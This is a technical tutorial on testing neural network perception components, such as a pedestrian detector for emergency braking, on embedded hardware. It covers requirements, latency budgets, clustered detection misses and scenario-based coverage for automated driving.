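# Verifying and testing neural network components on embedded hardware with timing limits

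## What is tested, and why ordinary software testing is not enough

A neural network component is a trained neural network, together with the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs, within a larger system. In a car, it may detect pedestrians in a camera image; in an aircraft, it may advise which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. It runs on a small computer inside the vehicle or device, called the target hardware, and must produce its answer in time to be useful. Before anyone relies on the component, its makers need evidence that it does its job on that hardware and within that time. Much of what engineers know about producing such evidence for handwritten software still applies. However, the usual measure of thorough testing, which is how much of the code the tests have run, does not apply because the code of a neural network component contains very little of its behaviour.

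### One image, from the camera to the brakes

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published SMIRK, a complete pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking, along with its requirements, training data and test results. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. But its structure follows an existing reference design and shows every stage an image must pass through.

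A forward-facing camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels while a radar tracks objects ahead. When the radar software calculates that the car will hit something within four seconds, a coordinating program passes the latest image to the pedestrian detector. Preparation code converts the image to the size, number range and memory layout that the network requires. The network, an off-the-shelf design called YOLOv5s, treats the image as a grid of cells, produces candidate boxes for each cell, and gives each box a confidence score. Post-processing then discards boxes that score below 0.448 and, where several boxes overlap, keeps only the one with the highest score. If a box remains, a second network tests whether the image resembles the training images, and a few handwritten rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The brake software acts only if the detection passes these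 checks.

SMIRK has no timings on an embedded computer, but *Input Resolution Matters* (Zhang, Machida and Carnevali, 2026) reports timings for a later network of the same YOLO family on one such computer, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX. Preparation took between 2 and 7 milliseconds on average, depending on the size of the source image. The network took about 20 milliseconds and post-processing about 3, for a total of 26 to 30 milliseconds. The network's time hardly changed with the size of the source image, because the preparation code always outputs an array of 640 by 640 pixels. These figures exclude the camera and image loading, since timing started only once the image was inside the detector's software.

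### What the network computes

The network performs only arithmetic. Each layer is a list of numbers. After the input layer, each number comes from one unit, often called a neuron or node. The unit multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights, using a separate weight for each, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, then leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is on if its total is positive and off if it is negative.

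*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and no biases. The three units of its first hidden layer have the weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). For the input (0, 1), their totals are 1, −2 and 1. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. The next three units have the weights (2, −7, 1), (3, 6, −5) and (−1, 4, 9), so their totals are 3, −2 and 8, and the layer outputs 3, 0 and 8. YOLOv5s does much the same with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights and biases, but it uses a "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero.

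A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's 7.5 million weights. It runs the network on images with known answers, measures the error with a cost function, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts it accordingly. SMIRK's developers went through their training images ten times, in batches of eight. The weights then stay fixed, even when the system is in use on the road. Running the finished network on new images is called inference, and it repeats the same multiplications for each image. The developers shape the behaviour only indirectly, through the training data and the layout of the network.

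### Requirements, conditions and deadlines

Verification means checking that the component meets its written requirements. One of SMIRK's requirements allows the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which a test team can check by counting misses on images the developers never used in training. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the intended use in the real environment. This is harder because the requirements may be wrong or incomplete. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a car whose detector meets them all could still run over someone who has fallen in the road.

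Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found a comparable gap in three systems that recognise traffic signs. The systems' detection scores, a standard measure from 0 to 100, were 20 to 30 points lower on continuous video from a moving vehicle than on still images. Testing against a requirement based on still images would not have revealed this drop.

"Verification" and "validation" also have other meanings. In ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles without any malfunction, verification deals with known hazardous scenarios and validation looks for unknown ones. Machine-learning developers call the images they use for tuning a "validation set", and the SMIRK team used such a set to choose its threshold of 0.448.

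The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. A scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time. "A pedestrian crosses from the left at 1 to 4 metres per second, starting 10 to 100 metres ahead" is a logical scenario because it gives ranges instead of exact values. Setting the speed to 2 metres per second, the distance to 50 metres and the path at right angles to the road makes it a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run.

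Latency is the time from when an input arrives to when the output is delivered, and the deadline is the latest time at which the output is still useful or safe. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second. If it must finish each image before the next one arrives, it has 100 milliseconds per image, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 metres. But a processing rate does not guarantee a latency, because a system that works on several images at once can deliver ten outputs a second, each half a second after its image arrived.

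Where a timing measurement starts also matters a great deal. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) describes a test of the whole chain in which the developers pointed the camera at a monitor and used colour changes on the screen as time marks. The median latency was 0.44 seconds and the minimum 0.35, both above the 0.3-second limit that the European telecommunications standards body ETSI sets for warnings to road users. The camera was the main cause of the delay, so timing the neural network alone would have missed it.

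### How engineers check handwritten code

For safety-critical software, engineers number every requirement and trace it to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. This lets them find requirements that were never implemented and functions that no requirement calls for.

They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran. Branch coverage checks whether each "if" went both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. Every condition inside a decision must be both true and false during testing, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, bases the choice of coverage measure on risk. According to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), it calls for statement coverage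 at the lowest integrity level and MC/DC at the highest.

Sun and colleagues illustrate MC/DC with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Together, tests 1 and 2 make each condition, and the outcome, both true and false. But all three conditions change between them, so nobody can tell which one changed the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in "a > 3", and their outcomes differ. Tests 3 and 4 isolate "b = 0" in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate "c ≠ 4".

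This works because the behaviour of handwritten code depends on which branches run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug, but a coverage report lists the branch that never ran, so the tester knows where to look.

### Why code coverage is uninformative for a network

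The program that runs the hidden layers of the toy network needs only a few lines:

```
for each layer
    for each unit in the layer
        total = bias of the unit
        for each number in the previous layer
            total = total + weight × number
        if total > 0: pass on total
        otherwise:    pass on 0
```

The input (0, 1) runs every line. The totals include both 1 and −2, so the "if" takes both branches. Because the "if" has only one condition, this also completes MC/DC, and a single test has reached 100% on all three measures. The input (0.1, 0.1) runs the same lines and leaves the coverage report unchanged, but the units of the second hidden layer switch from (on, off, on) to (on, on, off), so the network computes a different formula.

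Pei and colleagues found the same thing in full-size systems. In most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the network's neurons, so they proposed coverage criteria defined on neurons. One of their examples shows the kind of error that full code coverage can miss. A steering network correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

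Testing every on/off pattern would take too long and could still miss errors. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Each unit is either on or off, so there are at most 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, though many of these can never occur. The units are spread evenly over six hidden layers, 50 to a layer, and a standard geometric argument shows that each layer can cut any region of the five-dimensional input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces. That leaves at most about 2 × 10^38 patterns, which would still take more than 10^24 years to test at a million tests a second. Even then, one test per pattern could miss an error, because within a pattern the network is a linear formula, which can be right for some inputs and wrong for others.

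Tracing requirements has the same problem, because an engineer cannot link "identify pedestrians" to any line of code. Borg and colleagues traced most of their requirements to requirements on the data, for example that the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

Ordinary code checks are still useful. Preparation and post-processing code contains real branches, so coverage is as useful there as in any other software. The loops can also contain errors. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports an automatic analysis of the C and C++ code behind YOLO, which found a potential fault that could load incorrect but plausible weights. A detector with that fault might run normally but detect objects poorly.

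### Three further difficulties

**There is no full written specification.** For ACAS Xu, engineers could write rules such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a rule becomes intervals on the five inputs and a condition on the output. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for "pedestrian", because nobody can state which combinations of 360,960 pixel values show one. Developers have to use examples instead of a definition, and the pedestrians in SMIRK's training data were three simulated adults, two men and a woman. The testers sensibly used other figures, including a child and a road worker, but these are also only examples of an undefined concept.

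Requirements can be hard to state precisely even when the quantities involved are clear. In industrial controllers, a rule can be as plain as "never above 60°C". Yet Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that control engineers, safety engineers and specialists in formal proof commonly misunderstand one another, and often need several rounds to agree on a precise version.

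**The tested model changes before deployment.** Developers usually train a network on a large computer with high-precision numbers. They then convert it to another file format, use a compiler to rearrange its operations for the target chip, and often replace its numbers with low-precision ones (quantization). Any of these steps can alter an output. The conversion is also loosely specified. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the documentation of ONNX, a widely used exchange format, describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence and without a formula. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 calls for unit tests to run in an environment as close as possible to the target, and that where the two differ, engineers must analyse the differences and specify extra tests on the target. In a neural network, those differences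 can be spread over millions of numbers.

**A correct answer that arrives late is a failure.** All real-time software has this problem, but the usual accuracy test of a network cannot reveal it, because the score on stored images is the same whether each image took 20 milliseconds or two seconds. More training data cannot help either. SMIRK's tracing table links no data requirement to the requirement for ten images a second. The time depends on the hardware, on other programs that compete for it and, in some designs, on the image. The sign recogniser that Mishra and colleagues built for a Jetson Orin Nano spends about 20 milliseconds on each sign it classifies. Five signs in view therefore take about 100 milliseconds, SMIRK's entire allowance for an image, so a test on an empty road would reveal little about timing on a busy street.

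Engineers first set requirements for operating conditions, errors and deadlines, then develop scenarios and test sets that can check them. Next, they measure coverage, test robustness and prove properties of the network itself. After conversion, they compare the deployed network with the tested one, bound its execution time, and test accuracy, timing and fallback behaviour together on the target hardware. The last step is to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for the intended use.

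## Setting requirements for operating conditions, errors and deadlines

A safety goal describes what the whole vehicle must do, so nobody can test a neural network against it directly. SMIRK's goal is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detector only draws boxes on images, so its developers must work out which detection errors and delays would make the car violate the goal, and set limits on them.

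Borg and colleagues held a hazard workshop and identified one hazard for each half of the goal's "if and only if". The first is failing to brake for a pedestrian, which they rated as very severe, though they noted that the driver can still brake. The second is braking for no reason, which the driver can do nothing about. They derived numerical limits on the detector from each hazard. In addition to the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, they allowed at most one false detection per thousand images. At ten images a second, that would permit a false alarm every 100 seconds if the detector ran all the time. The limit makes sense only because it applies solely when the radar has already found an object on a collision course.

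Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) lists three sources for this decision: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the judgement of experts and users. SMIRK's developers took one of their limits, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from a worked example in that guidance. They checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

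### Writing the operating conditions as ranges

An operational design domain (ODD) is easiest to test when it is a list of attributes, each with a permitted range. The German PEGASUS project sorted the attributes into six layers, which *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses as its starting point. The ranges below are invented for a city car, the example used in the rest of this section.

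| Layer | Attribute | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | Gradient | −4% to 4% |
| Road furniture and rules | Speed limit | up to 50 km/h |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks | none |
| Moving objects | Pedestrian speed | 0 to 3 m/s |
| Environment | Light | at least 1,000 lux |
| Environment | Road surface | dry, allowing braking at 7 m/s² |
| Digital information | Map or radio link | not required |

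Testers can verify operating conditions when the requirements specify them as measurable ranges. For example, they can use a light meter to check whether a test took place at 1,000 lux, which isn't possible if the requirement only asks for "good" visibility. They later choose values for test scenarios from the same ranges.

Besides a range for each attribute, an ODD needs rules that link attributes, such as a lower speed limit on wet roads. Some combinations are impossible or unsafe even when each value is acceptable by itself. For instance, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed.

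The ODD also does not specify what the system must do under these conditions. Shinde and colleagues define a competency as the combination of a behaviour, an ODD context and evaluation criteria. The behaviour "change lanes" becomes testable when a team expands it to "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap" and sets limits on measured quantities such as acceleration.

### Deriving the conditions from data

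Sometimes nobody can list the conditions in advance, usually because the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, first published in January and later revised, propose building the ODD from recorded operation instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the attribute values, such as altitude and speed. The method then works as follows:

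1. Set aside some of the valid records for later calibration, and merge duplicates among the rest.
2. Give each remaining record a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the record itself, 0.61 one width away and 0.14 two widths away. The widths come from the typical spacing between neighbouring records, and isolated records get narrower bells.
3. Combine the scores at any point x with the formula α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. A point one width away from two records scores 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85.
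4. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, shrink the bells that contribute most until it no longer does.
5. Score the records set aside in step 1, and choose a threshold that excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%. Everything at or above the threshold belongs to the ODD.

The team tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 records) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925 records). The true ODDs were already known, so the team could check the results on a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true ODD, compared with 79% of all test points in the vertical case and 74% in the horizontal case. But with the threshold set for 10% exclusion, the method accepted only 59% of the valid points in the vertical case and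 46% in the horizontal case, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

The simplest alternative is a convex hull, the smallest surface without dents that encloses all the records. The team compared the hull with the new method on a region they had deliberately excluded, in which aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The hull wrongly included 55% of the test points there, and the new method 4.2%. When the team also gave the new method examples from the excluded region, its figure fell to 0.55%.

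This makes the method conservative about conditions it has no data on, but it cannot distinguish safe conditions from dangerous ones. If pilots or drivers regularly did something risky without consequences, both the records and the ODD include it. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the result as a supplement to expert judgement. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because in a synthetic test with five attributes, a fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points that should have been outside.

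### Dividing up the time

Suppose the city car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 7 m/s² that gives 13.9² / 14, or 13.8 metres. The remaining 16.2 metres last 1.17 seconds, and everything that happens before the brakes take full effect has to fit into that time. One possible division, with illustrative figures, is:

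| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image, exposure and transfer | 150 ms |
| Preparation, network and post-processing | 100 ms |
| Confirmation over five images | 400 ms |
| Planning | 50 ms |
| Brake actuation | 300 ms |
| Reserve | 170 ms |

The camera takes ten images a second, so a pedestrian who appears just after one image may not be captured for another 100 milliseconds. To avoid braking for a single false detection, the car brakes only if the network finds the pedestrian in at least three of five consecutive images. The fifth image comes 400 milliseconds after the first. The network's processing time of 100 milliseconds adds to the delay only once, because the network finishes each image before the next arrives.

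Each share has to be an upper limit, since an average would leave many encounters over budget. If the total exceeds 1.17 seconds by 100 milliseconds, the car starts braking 1.4 metres too late and hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h. The roadside detection system described earlier had a median delay of 0.44 seconds from camera to output. This budget allows 0.25 seconds for the same steps, so that delay would overrun it by 0.19 seconds, slightly more than the whole reserve.

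Engineers can shorten one stage, but that can tighten the limit on another. A camera with twice the frame rate would cut confirmation to 200 milliseconds, but the network would then have only 50 milliseconds per image. The budget also depends on the ODD. At 60 km/h, only 0.61 seconds remain before braking must begin. At 50 km/h on a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², 0.77 seconds remain. Neither is enough for the stages in the table, even without the reserve. Engineers have to redo this calculation before extending the ODD to faster or wetter roads.

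The type of deadline depends on the consequences of a late result. A deadline is hard if missing it once can cause the harm that the system is meant to prevent, as with the 1.17 seconds for full braking. A deadline is firm if a late result is useless but not dangerous in itself. Detection on a single image has a firm deadline because another image follows 100 milliseconds later. A deadline is soft if a late result is still useful, but less so, such as a dashboard warning symbol that appears after a slight delay.

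A requirement with a firm deadline should state how many results may be late, and within what period. In the city car, a late detection has the same effect as a missed one, so both must count toward the limit of two failures in five images.

A test can miss late outputs, depending on how it assigns times to them. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) describes two options. Testers can compare each detection with the true position when the sensor recorded it, which leaves out the computation time, or with the true position when the detection reaches the next program. SMIRK's requirements allow a position error of 50 centimetres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 36 milliseconds, but they don't specify which of these times to use.

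### From a hazard to a number of missed images

Accuracy per image is the wrong unit for a safety requirement because it doesn't show when the errors occur. The city car would still brake with seven isolated misses in a hundred images, since its rule tolerates two misses in five images. But seven misses in a row last 0.7 seconds, and the car travels almost ten metres in that time.

SMIRK also requires that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector miss a pedestrian at most once. If misses were independent, a detector with the 7% miss rate that the per-image requirement permits would achieve this in only 95.8% of sequences. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%.

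Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) noticed that safety cases often set a crash limit for the vehicle and a required accuracy for the detector, with no argument that one follows from the other. *The missing link* shows how to connect the two by multiplying three quantities: how often the dangerous situation arises, how likely the detector is to make a harmful series of errors in it, and how likely those errors are to end in a crash.

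In one example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and a lidar detector processes ten scans a second. The worst point to stop braking is 19.65 metres from the stopped car, where an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five scans, leads to a crash. But a tracking program keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 scans.

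The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test scans and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the team used upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. At those rates, and assuming misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 scans is 0.0000115 in ordinary scenes and 0.00206 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each type of scene is gives a total of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Nearly 90% of that total comes from crowded scenes, even though their measured miss rate was lower, because 67 scans were too few to rule out a much higher rate.

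They then assumed one such approach every 500 metres and that every series of 14 or more misses ends in a crash. This gave a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. At 36,000 scans an hour, that allows about one crash every 125 hours. Both assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate could be far lower. Still, a requirement should state its rate per hour or per encounter so that readers can see what it means.

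### Why misses come in runs

All these calculations assume that each miss is independent of the last. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that this is unrealistic, because a detector usually fails for reasons that last longer than one image. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for missed objects, lists sparse sensor returns, bad weather and objects that block the view as causes. For example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van is still half hidden a tenth of a second later.

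The city car shows how much this matters. It fails to confirm a pedestrian if the network misses at least three images out of five. With independent misses at 7%, the probability is:

10 × 0.07³ × 0.93² + 5 × 0.07⁴ × 0.93 + 0.07⁵ = 0.0031

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five misses. The car would fail in about 1 encounter in 325.

Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, and a detection by a miss 1.5% of the time. The network still misses 7% of images overall, so its score on a set of separate images is unchanged. But the probability of missing all five rises from 0.07⁵, less than two in a million, to 0.07 × 0.8⁴, or 2.9%. The 16 sequences with at least three misses have a total probability of 6.3%, so the system fails in 1 encounter in 16, 20 times the rate if misses were independent.

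The same calculation can derive a requirement from an acceptable failure rate. If the car may fail to confirm one pedestrian in a thousand, the miss rate per image can be as high as 4.8% if misses are independent, but only about 0.11% if they persist as above. An engineer who does not know how strongly misses cluster cannot choose between these limits. It is safer to set the limit per encounter and test it on continuous recordings, where runs of misses are visible.

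Salay and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their example. If the detector fails to recognise an unusual car once, it will probably keep failing. If 1% of stopped cars are of a kind it never recognises, at least 1 approach in 100 contains a dangerous series of misses, instead of 1 in 10,000, and the overall miss rate per scan can still be below 6.7%.

A tracking program can also assume, without stating it, that misses are independent. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a detector misses a car three times in a row after the tracker has followed it for some time. If the tracker assumes that each miss is independent and has a 5% probability, its estimate that the car is still there falls from 99.9% to 11%. If it assumes that one miss makes the next more likely, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

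The requirement must also define what counts as a miss, because two teams with different rules can get different miss rates from the same recording. The *Checklist* notes that testers may reasonably ignore a miss in one image in the middle of a track if it has no effect on driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which reuses the stopped-car example, counts a miss as hazardous only inside a marked region of interest.

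### Memory, power and heat

A network that meets its error and time limits on a development computer may not meet them in the vehicle, where it has less memory, limited power and often no fan. Developers should include the memory, power and cooling limits in the requirements from the start because these limits restrict which networks they can consider.

A neural network needs memory for its weights and for the intermediate results it stores while running. The 7.5 million weights of SMIRK's detector take up 30 megabytes at four bytes each, or 7.5 megabytes as 8-bit integers. A layer that produces 32 numbers for every cell of a 320 by 320 grid needs another 13 megabytes at four bytes each. The requirement should therefore limit peak memory while all the other programs on the computer are running.

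Power and heat also affect whether a component meets its deadline. Many processors slow down when they get too hot. If the clock speed falls by a third, a network limited by processor speed takes 30 milliseconds instead of 20. A short test on a cool computer will not show this. A usable requirement might read: "After two hours of continuous operation in air at 60°C, drawing no more than 15 watts, the component shall deliver each output within 100 milliseconds."

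### Recognising a bad requirement

Some requirements can't be tested as written, such as SMIRK's requirement that the detector perform as required in every situation the car may encounter within the operational design domain (ODD). No set of tests can establish this, and any failure would already have been found by testing a more specific requirement. The requirement becomes testable once it lists the conditions and gives a permitted failure rate for each.

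Other requirements use the wrong unit. "Detect 93% of pedestrians" does not specify whether the detector may miss pedestrians in scattered images or miss some people entirely. Rates per image are useful for comparing two versions of a network, but the safety limit should apply to encounters.

The third fault is leaving out a time limit, which readers can miss when the requirements include a number that looks like one. SMIRK's figure of ten images a second is a rate for the simulator's computer. It doesn't limit latency, and it doesn't apply to the hardware in a car.

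For the city car, a requirement without these faults could read: "When a pedestrian enters the lane 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h, within the listed light and road conditions, the system running on the target hardware shall confirm the pedestrian within 650 milliseconds in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters." The 650 milliseconds is the total of the first three rows of the time budget. The rate of 999 in 1,000 is a placeholder until the hazard analysis establishes an acceptable rate.

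## Building a scenario set and measuring its coverage

The requirement for the city car allows one failure in 1,000 encounters, so the test team has to decide which encounters to run. Testing only slow pedestrians in perfect light would satisfy the wording but show little about how the car handles difficult encounters. Waiting for difficult encounters on the road takes too long. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take billions of test kilometres to show that a fully autonomous car is safer than a human driver. In scenario-based testing, engineers instead describe situations beforehand and run them in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. A coverage measure then shows how much of the description the tests have exercised.

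### One cut-in at three levels of detail

The German project PEGASUS, whose six layers structure the city car's ODD, presented a complete method based on this idea in 2019. Engineers describe the driving environment layer by layer, divide it into logical scenarios, and vary the parameters of each one. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer set out the usual three levels of description in a 2018 paper.

A functional scenario is a sentence that experts can discuss, such as "a slower vehicle changes lanes and moves in just ahead of the city car". The table turns this sentence into a logical scenario, with ranges, and a concrete one, with fixed values. All the figures are illustrative:

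| Layer | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | two lanes in the same direction, gradient −4% to 4% | gradient 0% |
| Road furniture and rules | speed limit 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Temporary changes | none | none |
| Moving objects | city car at 35 to 50 km/h; other vehicle 5 to 20 km/h slower, moving in 10 to 30 m ahead over 2 to 5 s | 50 km/h; 20 km/h slower; 15 m ahead; 3 s |
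| Environment | dry, 1,000 to 30,000 lux, low sun in any direction | 10,000 lux, sun behind |
| Digital information | none | none |

The test also needs a pass criterion. Here, the city car must slow to the other vehicle's speed without touching it. A difference of 20 km/h is 5.6 metres per second, so the 15-metre gap would close in 2.7 seconds if nobody braked. The city car's time budget allows 1.17 seconds before the brakes take full effect, and the gap shrinks by 6.5 metres in that time. Braking at 7 m/s² uses another 2.2 metres. The car therefore needs 8.7 metres and should pass with 6.3 metres to spare if it keeps to its time budget.

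Shinde and colleagues give a similar example in which, at night and in rain, a vehicle cuts into the lane that the automated car is about to enter, 1.5 seconds from a collision. They raise the required time to collision by an illustrative 20% for these conditions. But they fill in only three of the six layers, so two teams could fill in the others differently and run different tests under the same name.

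The standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving on limited-access highways. It sorts critical scenarios into perception difficulties, such as low sun shining into the camera; difficulties with surrounding traffic, such as a cut-in; and vehicle control difficulties, such as a slippery road. The city car drives on urban streets, which are outside the standard's scope, but its developers can still use these categories to look for gaps in their scenario set.

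### Where scenarios come from

Experts can describe hazards that no camera has recorded and situations that follow from traffic law, but their lists are limited to what they can think of. Accident reports describe situations that have caused harm, but most involve human drivers, and an automated car may fail where people rarely do.

Recorded driving shows which speeds and gaps occur and how often. Argoverse 2, a public collection, contains 250,000 recordings of 11 seconds each from six US cities. Dangerous events are scarce even in a collection this large, and it contains no roads outside those cities. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes generative models as a way to produce the missing cases. For instance, a language model can turn a written description into a script for a simulator. But the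 script can read convincingly and still describe physically impossible motion. A cut-in that takes 0.3 seconds would require the vehicle to move sideways at about 12 metres per second. All the earlier reviews that Zhou and colleagues examined named validating scenarios as a major challenge, because scenario quality has no standard measures.

For the cut-in, experts can write the sentence that describes the scenario, and recordings can supply the ranges. If the recordings include cut-ins at 7 metres, the table's minimum of 10 metres is too high. The car needs 8.7 metres at the largest speed difference, so the tests would never include gaps shorter than the car needs.

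### Choosing values and counting combinations

A range contains infinitely many values, so the team has to pick a few, usually including both ends. Suppose it picks four values for each of eight factors: the city car's speed, the speed difference, the gap, the lane change duration, the vehicle type, the brightness, the sun's direction and the gradient. Combining them gives 4⁸, or 65,536, concrete scenarios.

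Combinatorial testing reduces this number by assuming that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. Pairwise testing requires every pair of values from different factors to appear in at least one test. Eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 4 × 4 combinations of values, so there are 448 value pairs. They also form 56 triples, each with 64 combinations, which gives 3,584 value triples. If the ODD rules out a combination, the team removes it from the total.

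Each test contains 28 value pairs, so covering all 448 takes at least 16 tests. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair occurred twice, which is impossible with more than five factors of four values each. A pairwise set for eight factors typically has 20 to 30 tests, a tiny fraction of the 65,536 possible combinations.

Such a set can miss a failure that depends on three factors. Suppose that low sun ahead delays the detection of the other vehicle by 0.3 seconds. The set uses speed differences of 5, 10, 15 and 20 km/h and gaps of 10, 15, 20 and 30 metres. At 20 km/h and 10 metres, the car normally has 1.3 metres to spare, but it closes another 1.7 metres during the delay, so it hits the other vehicle. With any other speed difference or gap in the set, it still avoids a collision, so the failure occurs only with one speed difference, one gap and one direction of the sun. These three factors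 have 64 combinations, and a set of 25 tests can contain at most 25 of them, so it can reach 100% pairwise coverage without including the one that fails.

Covering every triple would guarantee that the tests include this combination, but it would take at least 64 tests. Those tests would still leave out values between the chosen ones, such as a gap of 12 metres, and sequences of events, such as two cut-ins in quick succession.

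### Counting situations in traffic

Combinatorial coverage suits a single logical scenario with a fixed list of factors. A measure for a whole ODD has to account for the varying number of road users in real traffic.

Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each moment of traffic as a graph in which every road user is a node. Links show whether one road user is leading or following another, driving in a neighbouring lane, or coming the other way. Distance limits keep the graph small. For example, a leading vehicle is linked only if it is within 100 metres, and a neighbouring one only within 50. Their program also drops links that others already imply, so in a row of three cars it doesn't link the last directly to the first. It then searches the graph for 18 patterns they drew by hand. The cut-in pattern consists of three vehicles linked by leading and following, with a flag on each showing whether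 it has just changed lanes.

One study compared 17,000 Argoverse recordings with 2,050 scenes generated in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its 18 patterns matched 62% of the road users overall, and the rest were in arrangements that none of the patterns describes. The comparison also exposed gaps in the simulated traffic. Cut-outs, in which a leading vehicle leaves the lane and reveals another one ahead, appeared at intersections in 8.2% of the real recordings but only 0.3% of the simulated scenes.

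A pattern counts as present regardless of speeds and distances, so cut-ins at 10 metres and 30 metres count as the same pattern. The researchers therefore also compared speeds within each pattern. They marked a gap wherever a speed range held at least 0.5% of the real data and its share of the simulated data was less than 15% of its share of the real data. In scenes with a leading and a neighbouring vehicle, the simulator had too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. This comparison can help improve a simulated scenario set, but it uses traffic in six US cities as the standard.

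*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) counts types of conflict instead, such as turning across another vehicle's path. It uses 68 of the 95 conflict types from SHRP2, a US study that recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. Labelling a scene by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, so the team had 10,000 scenes labelled mostly by an automated tool and trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 of them. That model labelled another 80,000 scenes, and the team used these labels to train a much smaller network, also called SCOUT. The smaller network works from data that the car's perception software has already computed, and takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model.

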